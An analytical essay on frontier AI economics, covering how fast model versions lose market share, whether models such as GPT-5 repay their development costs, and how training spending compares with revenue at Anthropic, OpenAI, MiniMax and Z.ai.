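Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even though each of its versions lost its customers within months. It kept its lead by releasing new ones. Of the 30 frontier versions released in that period, 8 were Anthropic's, and the median Anthropic release came a week after a rival's.

Zhang and colleagues estimate how quickly a developer would lose its position if it stopped releasing models while its rivals carried on:

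yearly loss of share = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the developer's own share of the market, and g is how fast the best models improve. They estimate θ at 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation better gets about fifteen times the share, and g at 1.03 standard deviations a year. They assume that three large developers each have 27 percent of the market and that free and smaller alternatives have the other 19 percent. The developer's share would then fall by about 2.07 log points a year, which means losing half of it in four months and 87 percent in a year.

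If every developer that keeps its weights secret stopped at once, only the remaining 19 percent of the market would go on improving. Those that stopped would then lose 41 percent of their share a year (0.53 log points), and half of it in about sixteen months. So roughly three quarters of what a developer loses by stopping alone is due to the other large developers. The comparison with two drinks companies that each advertise because the other does is therefore a good one, though the developers would still lose a lot by stopping together.

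These two rates are calculated, since nobody has observed a leading developer stop. For a single version, the same formula gives a first-year loss of 2.78 log points, compared with a measured 2.56, which is good support for the general size of the rates. The estimate for everyone stopping is less certain because it assumes that freely available models would keep improving at the frontier's pace. Their developers learn partly from the leaders' models and might slow down too.

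Alternatives to the large developers' models might also become a bigger threat. The gap between the best model overall and the best freely available one roughly halved over the period, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues calculate that narrowing the gap by that much would raise the alternatives' market share from 19 to 39 percent. The large developers would then lose about two thirds of their share each year (1.09 log points), even if they all stopped together.

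In the earlier example, a developer that stopped training collected about $20 billion in total, because its earnings of $10 billion halved every year. In a market that wasn't growing, earnings that fell by 2.07 log points a year would cut that total to about $11 billion. The developer would then do better to keep training and make $4 billion a year, which would put it ahead within three years. If all the large developers stopped, it would collect about $24 billion.

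Customers with long contracts would leave more slowly than OpenRouter's, which would raise both totals. Buyers also seem to have become less sensitive to capability. The estimate of θ fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, possibly because the few models with most of the traffic had become more alike. If that continues, a developer that stops training new models will lose customers more slowly, and each new model will win fewer customers.

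## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

A model passes the payback test if, while customers still want it, it earns at least as much gross profit as the developer spent to create it. Gross profit is the model's revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Amodei's example of a $100 million model that brings in $200 million passes easily, but real frontier models lose half of their market share in about three months, and estimates of what one cost can differ tenfold depending on what they include.

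### How much a model has to earn

Zhang and colleagues turned their measurements of lost market share into a payback condition. They take a version's revenue in its fourth week on sale and convert it to a yearly rate, R. They then work out how many years of revenue at that rate the version's whole life is worth, discounting later revenue by 10 percent a year. Call that number M, the gross margin m and the cost of the model C. The version repays its cost if

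m × M × R ≥ C

M is usually well below one year and depends on how fast the whole market grows while the version loses share. The table gives the yearly revenue rate a version needs in its fourth week for each dollar of cost.

| Growth of the market in a year | M (years) | Needed at a 40% margin | Needed at a 60% margin | Needed at an 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $6.30 | $4.20 | $3.10 |
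| 2.7 times | 0.53 | $4.70 | $3.10 | $2.40 |
| 4.5 times | 0.65 | $3.80 | $2.60 | $1.90 |
| 12 times, as on OpenRouter | 1.20 | $2.10 | $1.40 | $1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues use a 60 percent margin and the two middle rows, which are close to the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2025. To earn back its cost, a version then needs annualized revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost within a month of launch. They assume that a final training run costs $0.1 billion to $1 billion, based on *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, so the version needs roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $10 billion in mid-2025, so a new version with a $1 billion training run would have needed to bring in nearly a third of that amount.

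Earning back a model's cost has become easier since then. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so $3 billion is now a much smaller share of its sales. Its margin has also improved from the 40 percent reported for 2025. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that it was above 80 percent in September 2026, before training costs and payments to distributors. Doubling the margin halves the revenue a model needs. Slower growth would raise the revenue needed, by about 60 percent if the market stopped growing instead of growing 4.5 times a year.

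### One model, two costs

Suppose a model version is earning $2 billion a year in its fourth week, in a market that grows 4.5-fold a year, and the developer keeps 60 percent of the revenue after paying to serve customers. Its lifetime revenue is worth 0.65 × $2 billion, or $1.3 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $780 million. That covers the final training run, which cost $300 million, but not the $3 billion spent on all the computing for development, including experiments and abandoned models.

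| Cost counted | Cost ($ million) | Lifetime gross profit ($ million) | Result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | 300 | 780 | +480 |
| All development compute | 3,000 | 780 | −2,220 |

The developer earned back more than two and a half times what it spent on the final run, but only just over a quarter of what it spent on all development compute. Neither row includes researchers' salaries, which would make the second result worse.

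The proportions in the example are realistic. Zhang and colleagues found cost estimates for the final training runs of ten models whose developers keep the weights secret. At a 60 percent margin, the models' lifetime gross profits ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of the final run, with a median of 2.6. But final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing in 2025, so a model would have to earn more than ten times the cost of its final run to cover its share of the research, and at least half of the ten fell short of that.

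These ratios are rough because most of the cost estimates are low-confidence and no developer publishes revenue by model. Zhang and colleagues split each company's reported revenue among its model versions by their shares of its sales on OpenRouter, which is crude for OpenAI because ChatGPT subscribers don't buy there. For the 52 versions they could follow from launch, lifetime revenue typically equaled 0.41 years of revenue at the fourth-week rate, which is close to the no-growth row of the first table.

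There is better evidence that the final run is a small part of the total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) measured the computing behind Moshi, a speech model, including the experiments. The final run took 0.9 to 15.5 percent of the total, depending on the component and training phase. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the rest. Moshi is far smaller than a frontier model, so the percentages may not carry over, but they suggest that the more novel the work, the more a developer spends on runs it never releases.

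### The case of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues made the most careful attempt to apply the test to a real model in their study of GPT-5, published in January 2026. In March, they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing spending after hearing from people familiar with OpenAI's finances.

Sevilla and colleagues had figures for OpenAI as a whole but not for each model, so they treated everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model as one "GPT-5 bundle". The bundle includes the older GPT-4o, ChatGPT subscriptions and sales to software developers, and covers the period from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on 11 December.

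They estimated revenue from two reported monthly figures, just over $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion at the end of the year. Growth between the two gives a total of about $6.1 billion for the period. To estimate the cost of inference, they started with a reported gross margin of 33 percent for all of 2025 and assumed that costs rose in line with revenue. Adding $0.2 billion for other servers and networking brought the cost to $4.3 billion. That left a gross profit of about $1.8 billion, which they rounded to $2 billion. They put the margin at roughly 30 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 25 to 45 percent.

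The cost of developing GPT-5 was harder to pin down. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025:

- $8.3 billion on computing for research
- $4.6 billion on researchers' pay, including shares
- $1 billion on data
- about $1 billion on other computing, offices and administration

No one can say how much of OpenAI's 2025 research spending went into GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent between releasing o3, its previous leading model, in April and launching GPT-5 in August. Research spending was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so those four months accounted for about 35 percent of the 2025 total, or a little over $5 billion.

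GPT-5 therefore earned back less than half of its cost in gross profit before OpenAI replaced it. At the same monthly profit, it would have needed about eleven months to earn back the full cost. It was OpenAI's top model for four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months.

The result holds despite most of the uncertainty in the inputs. Even with a 45 percent margin, the top of the interval, gross profit would be $2.7 billion, only about half of the cost. The cost estimate is also low, because OpenAI had worked on the model long before April, and earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably contributed to it. However, some of the research will help OpenAI's later models, and a fair test wouldn't count that part as a cost of GPT-5.

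OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked after the study, suggest that Sevilla and colleagues slightly underestimated both GPT-5's gross profit and its research and development cost. The accounts' 43 percent gross margin would give the GPT-5 bundle a gross profit of about $2.6 billion. Research and development spending rose by over $11 billion from at least $5 billion in 2024, so the 2025 total was probably above $16 billion and GPT-5's share above $5.5 billion. The model still falls well short of earning back that share.

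Sevilla and colleagues concluded that, if GPT-5 was typical, developing and running AI models lost money "at least for now". They didn't conclude that GPT-5 was a mistake, and a model that loses money can still attract customers and help its developer raise money from investors for the next one.

### The cost of serving people who don't pay

Free ChatGPT users accounted for about $3.5 billion of OpenAI's $8 billion inference bill in 2025. Excluding that cost would raise the company's gross margin from 33 percent to about 66 percent.

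Applying this to the GPT-5 period would raise gross profit from $1.8 billion to about $3.8 billion. The table combines the two choices of which users and which costs to count. It assumes that GPT-5's final training run cost no more than about $350 million, the amount Epoch AI's figures imply for GPT-4.5, which used more computing.

| Cost counted | Cost ($ billion) | Result with all inference ($ billion) | Result with paying users' inference only ($ billion) |
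|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 0.35 at most | +1.4 or more | +3.4 or more |
| Research computing, April to August | 2.9 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| All research and development, April to August | 5.3 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

The treatment of free users changes the result only in the middle row. GPT-5 earns back the cost of its final training run however they are counted, but not the cost of all the research, even if serving them costs nothing.

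If free users count as marketing, the roughly $2 billion spent serving them in those four months is a marketing expense that OpenAI has to pay out of its gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues left this cost out of their $0.5 billion marketing estimate because they had already included it in inference.

OpenAI could also earn money from free users without charging them. In *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued just after GPT-5's launch that the model had disappointed heavy users because OpenAI had built it for the more than 700 million people who used ChatGPT for free, and that the company's largest opportunity was to get those people to pay indirectly. If OpenAI earns money this way, the test should include both the cost of serving free users and the revenue they bring in.

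Revenue from free users is small so far. OpenAI began showing ads to some users after GPT-5's time as its leading model, and projected revenue of $2 per free user in 2026, rising to $15 by 2030. With about 900 million users, that is roughly $2 billion in 2026, a little over half of what free users cost in 2025, and about $14 billion in 2030. If the 2030 projection proves right, free users will help later models earn back their costs, but the revenue will come too late to help GPT-5.

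### A version, a family or the whole stream

How much a model has to earn back depends on the decision being made. A developer about to start a final training run can't recover the money already spent on experiments, so it should go ahead if the model will earn more than the run and later refinement will cost. For that decision, the right comparison is between a single version's earnings and the cost of its final run, and a median return of 2.6 times suggests that most of these runs were worth doing.

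A training run can earn back its cost and still be too big to maximize profit. Suppose a $1 billion run would earn $2.5 billion in gross profit and a $3 billion run would earn $3.6 billion. Both repay their cost, but the extra $2 billion of spending adds only $1.1 billion in gross profit. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) works out how fast a profit-maximizing developer would raise its training budget. Rapid growth can be profitable as long as hardware and training methods keep improving quickly. If hardware stops improving, the fastest growth that even the paper's most permissive case allows is below the fivefold yearly increase it gives for actual spending.

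A version's share of sales can also be a misleading guide to whether it earns back its cost. In August 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that the leading developers would have trouble earning back the cost of their newest models because businesses preferred cheaper ones. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that Fable, Anthropic's most capable model, drew only 11 percent of the company's revenue. But if that share held for all of Anthropic's third-quarter sales, Fable was bringing in about $7.5 billion a year. At a 60 percent margin, that is enough to repay a cost of $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion under the rule Zhang and colleagues use.

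Several versions often share one base model, so some people prefer to test whether the whole family earns back its cost. A Hacker News commenter, nl, objected to the GPT-5 study on these grounds, suspecting that OpenAI should spread part of the cost over the whole GPT-5 series. In the worked example, if the $3 billion of development paid for four versions that each earned $780 million, the family would bring in $3.1 billion, just enough to repay its cost. Adding the four versions' earnings is fair because the measured loss of market share already includes customers who moved to the developer's own newer versions.

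Sevilla and colleagues similarly extended their calculation to GPT-5.2. OpenAI earned about another $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5.2's first three months as its default model, which brought the total for the series to about $4 billion. But GPT-5.2 also needed its own research, and counting at least two more months of spending raised the cost above $7 billion. They thought the series might break even after another three months if the true cost was near that minimum.

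It isn't clear that GPT-5.2 belonged in the family. OpenAI reportedly built it on a new architecture, and its training data was more recent, so it may have had a different base model. A family test needs a rule for which versions count. Without one, a developer could keep adding versions until the total turned positive.

The whole stream of releases needs no rule for dividing revenue and research among models, because it includes all of both. Sevilla and colleagues' method comes close to testing whether the stream earns back its cost. They charge GPT-5 with everything OpenAI spent on research since the previous leading model. If they did the same for each later model, they would eventually charge the whole research budget to one model or another. The results would then follow the company's gross profit and research spending, with the costs counted a few months late.

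A developer that counts only final training runs leaves more than nine tenths of its research computing out of its models' costs. It could then report that every model it released was profitable and still lose money every year, even if its spending had stopped growing.

Zhang and colleagues also think the test should apply to the stream of models, because much of the return comes from capability that carries forward to later ones. They argue this is why companies keep investing in versions that struggle to repay their own cost. The explanation works only if the stream makes money, and OpenAI's did not in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year.

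Anthropic's recent models seem to have repaid the computing behind them within a quarter in 2026, whereas GPT-5 would have needed most of a year. Azhar reported that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, which is at least $13.6 billion of the roughly $17 billion it earned in the third quarter. At a gross margin of 80 percent, those models earned about $10.9 billion in gross profit in three months. That is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of the year, which was $8.9 billion including the cost of serving customers.

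That comparison leaves out researchers' pay and payments to distributors, and it assumes that the new models had the same margin as the old ones. At a 60 percent margin they would have earned about $8.2 billion, probably still more than the development part of the bill. Anthropic was also spending more on the models that would follow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

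Another test of whether a company's stream of models pays for itself is how much of its investors' money it has used up. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed its prospectus. Over its whole history, it had spent only about $10 billion more than its customers paid it, including the cost of models it had not yet released. The $10 billion somewhat understates its net costs, because it pays staff partly in shares.

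Anthropic has committed to spending far more in future, and Mowshowitz estimates its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Williams thinks annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. If growth slows before then, Anthropic will have to pay for computing it ordered for a larger business, and models that would have repaid their cost at today's growth rate may not.

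## Whether training takes a smaller share of revenue as companies grow

If revenue grows faster than training costs, training takes a smaller share of revenue, and a company can eventually pay for its next model with what customers spend on the current one. Whether training is an investment or a running cost then matters much less. Altman relied on this reasoning when he predicted that inference would eventually outweigh training, as did Lovely when he argued that a company that makes money on each customer can outgrow a large fixed cost.

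Training costs have been rising too, though, and company accounts show which has grown faster so far.

### Anthropic's computing bill by quarter

Anthropic has published the most detailed record. It spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post about the October prospectus. The amended prospectus of 2 November added a third quarter, when the figure went back up.

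| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Computing and infrastructure ($ million) | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | 940 | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 1,390 | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 2,050 | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 2,960 | $1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 3,390 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 5,560 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 9,863 | $0.58 |

Some of the computing figures are rounded because they were calculated from ratios and growth rates in press accounts of the filing. The first three quarters of 2025 add up to $4.38 billion, which matches Sacra's nine-month figure, and the first half of 2026 matches the $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

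Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $9.5 billion and its computing bill by $2.6 billion, or 27 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the next quarter, revenue grew by another $5.4 billion and the computing bill by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar.

Anthropic's operating result followed the same pattern. The company lost $1.7 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026, made $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third.

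Some figures that circulated before the amendment were wrong or out of date. Mowshowitz quotes a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Anthropic's filing reported $16.956 billion and 15 percent. The two sets of figures imply adjusted profits about $0.7 billion apart, mostly because of the difference in margin.

According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, Anthropic had told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Revenue came in about $650 million higher and profit about $415 million higher. More than 60 cents of each dollar of unexpected revenue therefore became profit, as one would expect if the company had already paid for most of its computing.

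### What the compute efficiency ratio measures

Anthropic reports the inverse ratio, revenue divided by computing and infrastructure expense, and calls it "compute efficiency". The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, treats it as a measure of operating leverage, a company's ability to widen its margin by growing revenue faster than costs. He gives two slightly different figures for the last quarter of 2025, 67 cents of sales per dollar of computing and a ratio of 0.69. The table above uses 0.69.

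A ratio above 1 means that revenue exceeds the computing bill, but the company can still lose money because it also has to pay for staff, marketing and everything else. In the third quarter those other costs came to 45 percent of revenue, so Anthropic needed a ratio of at least 1.82 to break even. In the second quarter they came to 44 percent, and Anthropic comfortably exceeded the break-even ratio of 1.77.

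The ratio also goes up if a company trains less. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue and spends $2 billion on serving customers and $4 billion on developing models, for a ratio of 1.67. If it cut development to $1 billion, the ratio would double to 3.33, and the loss of customers as its models fell behind would show up only in later quarters. Investors therefore can't tell from the ratio alone whether a company is using its chips more efficiently or neglecting its next model.

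Anthropic's preferred measure of efficiency includes all training in its denominator as soon as the company incurs the cost. In that sense the measure treats training as a running cost, even though Anthropic's chief executive is the best-known defender of the investment view.

### Why the share rose in the third quarter

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss in its amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

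The loss came from the donations, which are unrelated to computing. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5 percent of revenue, almost exactly its second-quarter margin.

The price of short-term computing could explain the whole rise in computing's share of revenue. Anthropic doesn't say how much more it paid than it would have under long contracts. If the premium was 50 percent, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and computing would have taken 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it had in the second quarter. If the premium was 20 percent, computing would have taken 53 cents, and the premium would explain only half of the rise.

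The second quarter may be a poor baseline, however. Zitron pointed out that SpaceX gave Anthropic a reduced price for computing in May and June. Some of the fall to 48 cents therefore came from a temporary discount, and a quarter at full price would have looked worse even if Anthropic had bought nothing at short notice.

Lower prices played a small part. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, computing would have taken 56 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58.

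*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not it fills the seats. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so computing's share of revenue in a single quarter depends on how well the company predicted demand more than a year earlier and on how much training it chose to do. Anthropic turned to the short-term market because it had predicted too little demand, and predicting too much would leave it with idle chips. Either mistake raises computing's share of revenue.

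Anthropic's operating costs excluding computing, such as staff, fell from 64 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 44 percent in the second and, leaving out the donation charge, 33 percent in the third. Revenue has most clearly outgrown the costs least related to training.

### How much of the computing was training

None of these ratios separates training from inference. Anthropic reports a single expense for computing and infrastructure that covers both, and Sacra warns that it can't be used to calculate gross margin. However, Downing used the filing to show that most of the first-half computing bill went to development.

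If at least half of the $8.9 billion went to development, Anthropic spent at most $4.5 billion on serving customers, or 27 percent of its first-half revenue, so its margin after inference was at least 72 or 73 percent. Reuters reported a margin above 80 percent for September, and Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts it at 85 percent. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because companies differ on whether to count free users and payments to distributors.

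With a margin m and an efficiency ratio E, the development computing behind each dollar of revenue is

1/E − (1 − m)

The first term is total spending on computing per dollar of revenue, and the second is the part spent on serving customers. The table applies this calculation to the last two quarters.

| Margin before training | Development computing per dollar of revenue, Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
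| 75% | $0.23 | $0.33 |
| 80% | $0.28 | $0.38 |
| 85% | $0.33 | $0.43 |

If the margin stayed constant, training took 10 cents more of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter than in the second. The margin may have fallen, since some of the expensive short-term chips probably served customers. But it would have had to fall by 10 points for training's share to stay level. If it was still above 80 percent in September, it would have had to be above 90 percent in the spring, which no report has suggested. So training probably took a larger share, although part of the increase paid for higher chip prices instead of more research.

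Research computing took about 91 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, compared with 35 cents in the first half of 2026 and 38 cents in the third quarter, assuming an 80 percent margin. The 2025 share uses Epoch AI's estimate, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Those add up to $6.8 billion, a little below the $7.3 billion total in the filed quarterly figures, so the reports were roughly right.

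On the same assumption, Anthropic's spending on research computing rose from about $1 billion a quarter in 2025 to $2.8 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 and $6.5 billion in the third quarter. That is more than a sixfold increase in a little over a year, twice the threefold growth in computing that Amodei had described to Patel. The share fell because revenue grew about fifteenfold over the same period, far faster than the tenfold rise in Amodei's example.

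### Two other profit figures in the same accounts

According to Yicai, Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first nine months of 2026 was $4.1 billion, excluding settlement costs, share-based pay and donations. Under standard accounting rules, the company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so the exclusions came to about $5.4 billion, or 16 percent of revenue.

The adjusted margin shows the same trend in training as the standard margin, because both deduct all computing costs. It rose from −159 percent in the first half of 2025 to 10 percent in the first half of 2026, then fell from 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 15 percent in the third. The adjusted margin leaves out about $3.4 billion in costs besides the matching donations. If half of that was stock paid to researchers, development took about 5 cents more of each dollar of revenue than the computing figures show.

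Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 reflects the accounting for convertible notes. The company had borrowed from investors by issuing these notes, which turn into shares. If a company sells a note that converts into shares worth $100 million, and the shares then triple in value, it owes the investor shares worth $300 million. It therefore records a $200 million loss, although it will hand over shares rather than cash.

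Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss to notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion to fair-value accounting on its agreements to sell notes. Those two items plus the $0.7 billion operating loss, minus $1.1 billion of interest income, come within about $0.1 billion of the reported total. Training affects only the operating loss. The losses on the notes and the agreements to sell them grew because investors thought the company was worth more.

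### What Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to disclose

Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly direct the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for AI companies to publish more about their business. A day after the amended filing, they argued that investors still couldn't judge whether Anthropic's computing would earn a return, and they urged the SEC to ask for more information.

Strauss and O'Reilly's first complaint is about what Anthropic discloses of its dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in it, sell it computing and resell its models. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, but Strauss and O'Reilly found no figures for what it earns through each company or pays to each. They also said Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing from the three companies, despite SEC rules on contracts that a business substantially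 depends on.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many tokens it processes, what it earns and spends per token, or how much of its contracted computing capacity has been delivered and is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that oil and gas producers must report their output, average price and cost per barrel under common definitions. They want AI developers to do the same, using a shared definition of a token.

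Token figures would help show whether training takes a smaller share of revenue as companies grow. Suppose a company processed 1,000 trillion tokens in a quarter at an average cost of $3 per million. Serving customers would have cost $3 billion, so a $10 billion computing bill would include $7 billion for development. Anyone could then track training's share each quarter without guessing the profit margin on serving customers.

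Tokens vary much more than barrels of oil, however. Anthropic charges $10 for a million output tokens from Sonnet 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1, so an average across the two would change whenever customers switched models. Companies would give investors more information, and need fewer agreed definitions, if they reported computing for inference and development separately. MiniMax and Z.ai already disclose enough for outsiders to separate the two.

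Anthropic has a commercial reason to resist disclosing its cost per token. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices in response to the economics Anthropic has already made public, and cost per token would be more useful to a rival than anything in the present accounts. Applying the same rule to every developer would remove some of that disadvantage, but OpenAI had not yet published a prospectus. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November and listed its shares the same month.

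### OpenAI's share fell and its losses grew

The best figures for OpenAI are the audited 2025 accounts leaked to Zitron, which the Financial Times also reported. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they show costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's research computing took a smaller share of revenue in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and $8.3 billion in 2025. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion, so research computing fell from about $1.35 per dollar of revenue to 64 cents. If the 2024 spending was anywhere from $4 billion to $6 billion, the first figure would be between $1.08 and $1.62, still well above 64 cents.

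Payments to Microsoft suggest that the 2025 estimate may be low. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of the whole $34 billion. With a gross margin of 43 percent, the cost of revenue was about $7.4 billion, and Microsoft's part was about $6 billion. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft around $10 billion for other things. Some of that may be Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's revenue. If all of it were research computing, the share would be 77 cents per dollar of revenue, still well below the year before.

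Computing is only part of research spending. OpenAI's total research and development spending, which includes researchers' pay, probably exceeded $16 billion, or more than $1.20 for each dollar of revenue. Sales would not have covered it even if serving customers had cost nothing. Gross profit grew by much less than research spending that year, so the loss grew even though research computing's share of revenue fell.

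OpenAI has published no accounts for 2026, and Parekh expects it to go public in 2027. Investors seem to have become more cautious. Yicai cites market reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's gross margin was 43 percent in 2025 and is projected to reach at least 70 percent by 2029. In 2025 the company spent about 51 percent of its computing budget on research and the rest on inference. With the same division, each dollar it spent on computing would earn it 63 cents before other costs at a 70 percent margin, but lose it 14 cents at a 43 percent margin. Whether OpenAI becomes profitable therefore depends at least as much on cheaper inference and paying users as on slower growth in training spending.

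### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese developers went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI could use their prospectuses to break down their spending more clearly than anyone can for OpenAI or Anthropic.

| $ million | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Research computing | 142 | 183 |
| Inference computing | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
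| Other | 86 | 48 |
| All expenses | 314 | 312 |

MiniMax spent $2.68 on research computing for each dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent $6.78. After paying for inference, MiniMax had $15 million left and Z.ai had $18 million. At those margins, MiniMax's revenue would have to grow about 9.5-fold to cover its research computing, and Z.ai's about tenfold. To cover all their other costs as well, MiniMax's revenue would have to grow about 18-fold and Z.ai's about 17-fold.

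Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that in little more than a year, so this isn't impossible. But the calculation assumes that research spending stays constant, and it would rise if the two companies tried to keep up with developers that spend at least thirty times as much. Z.ai also can't gain much from improving its margin, because its margin is already good.

Each company's figures cover a single period, before either had raised money from its listing. They can't show whether the share is falling.

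### The companies side by side

The next table puts the accounts on the same basis, in order of revenue. All the costs are in dollars per dollar of revenue.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ million) | Development computing | All computing | All operating costs | Source of the development figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 6.78 | 7.11 | 11.56 | Prospectus |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 2.68 | 3.40 | 5.92 | Prospectus |
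| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 2.16 | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13,070 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 2.60 | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16,286 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.04 | Assumes an 80% margin |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 16,956 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.03 | Assumes an 80% margin |

Development takes a smaller share of revenue at the companies with more revenue, and Z.ai's share is about eighteen times Anthropic's. This fits the hope that training will take a smaller share as companies grow. But the ranking also partly reflects which companies had a successful product, because revenue is the denominator. A company that spent a lot on a model and found no buyers would appear near the top of the table, whatever its training policy.

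Anthropic and OpenAI also show that size alone doesn't determine the share of revenue spent on training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had somewhat more revenue than OpenAI had in all of 2025, and it spent about half as much on development computing per dollar of revenue. Anthropic has far fewer free users to serve and sells mostly to businesses that pay by usage.

All the figures in Anthropic's 2025 row come from press reports, which put revenue slightly below the $4,585 million the company later filed. In the OpenAI row, only revenue and operating costs come from company accounts. In Anthropic's two 2026 rows, everything except the development figure comes from company accounts. Nobody outside the two companies has directly measured the split between development and inference at either one. The split for the Chinese companies comes from their prospectuses, but the trend is missing.

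### Forecasts that training will level off

Several people expect training's share of revenue to fall further because they think training spending will grow more slowly. Amodei told Patel that he expected the share of the industry's computing used for training to become steady in a year or two, and gave half as an example. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* also implies that spending can't keep growing at its recent pace if hardware stops improving.

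Anthropic has so far moved away from Amodei's example. At an 80 percent margin, development took about 58 percent of its computing in the second quarter of 2026 and 66 percent in the third. One quarter with expensive chips doesn't refute a forecast for 2027 or 2028, but the accounts show no sign yet that the levelling-off has begun.

Amodei expects training to take a smaller share of revenue because of diminishing returns, but that reasoning weakens if AI makes each dollar of research more productive. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Yicai explains the threshold as AI producing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Later that month, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A developer in that position has a strong reason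 to put more computing into research, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to do so.

Faster research might instead let a developer reach the same model quality for less money. But a rival with the same tools could do so too, and a developer that spent its savings on a better model would win customers from one that didn't.

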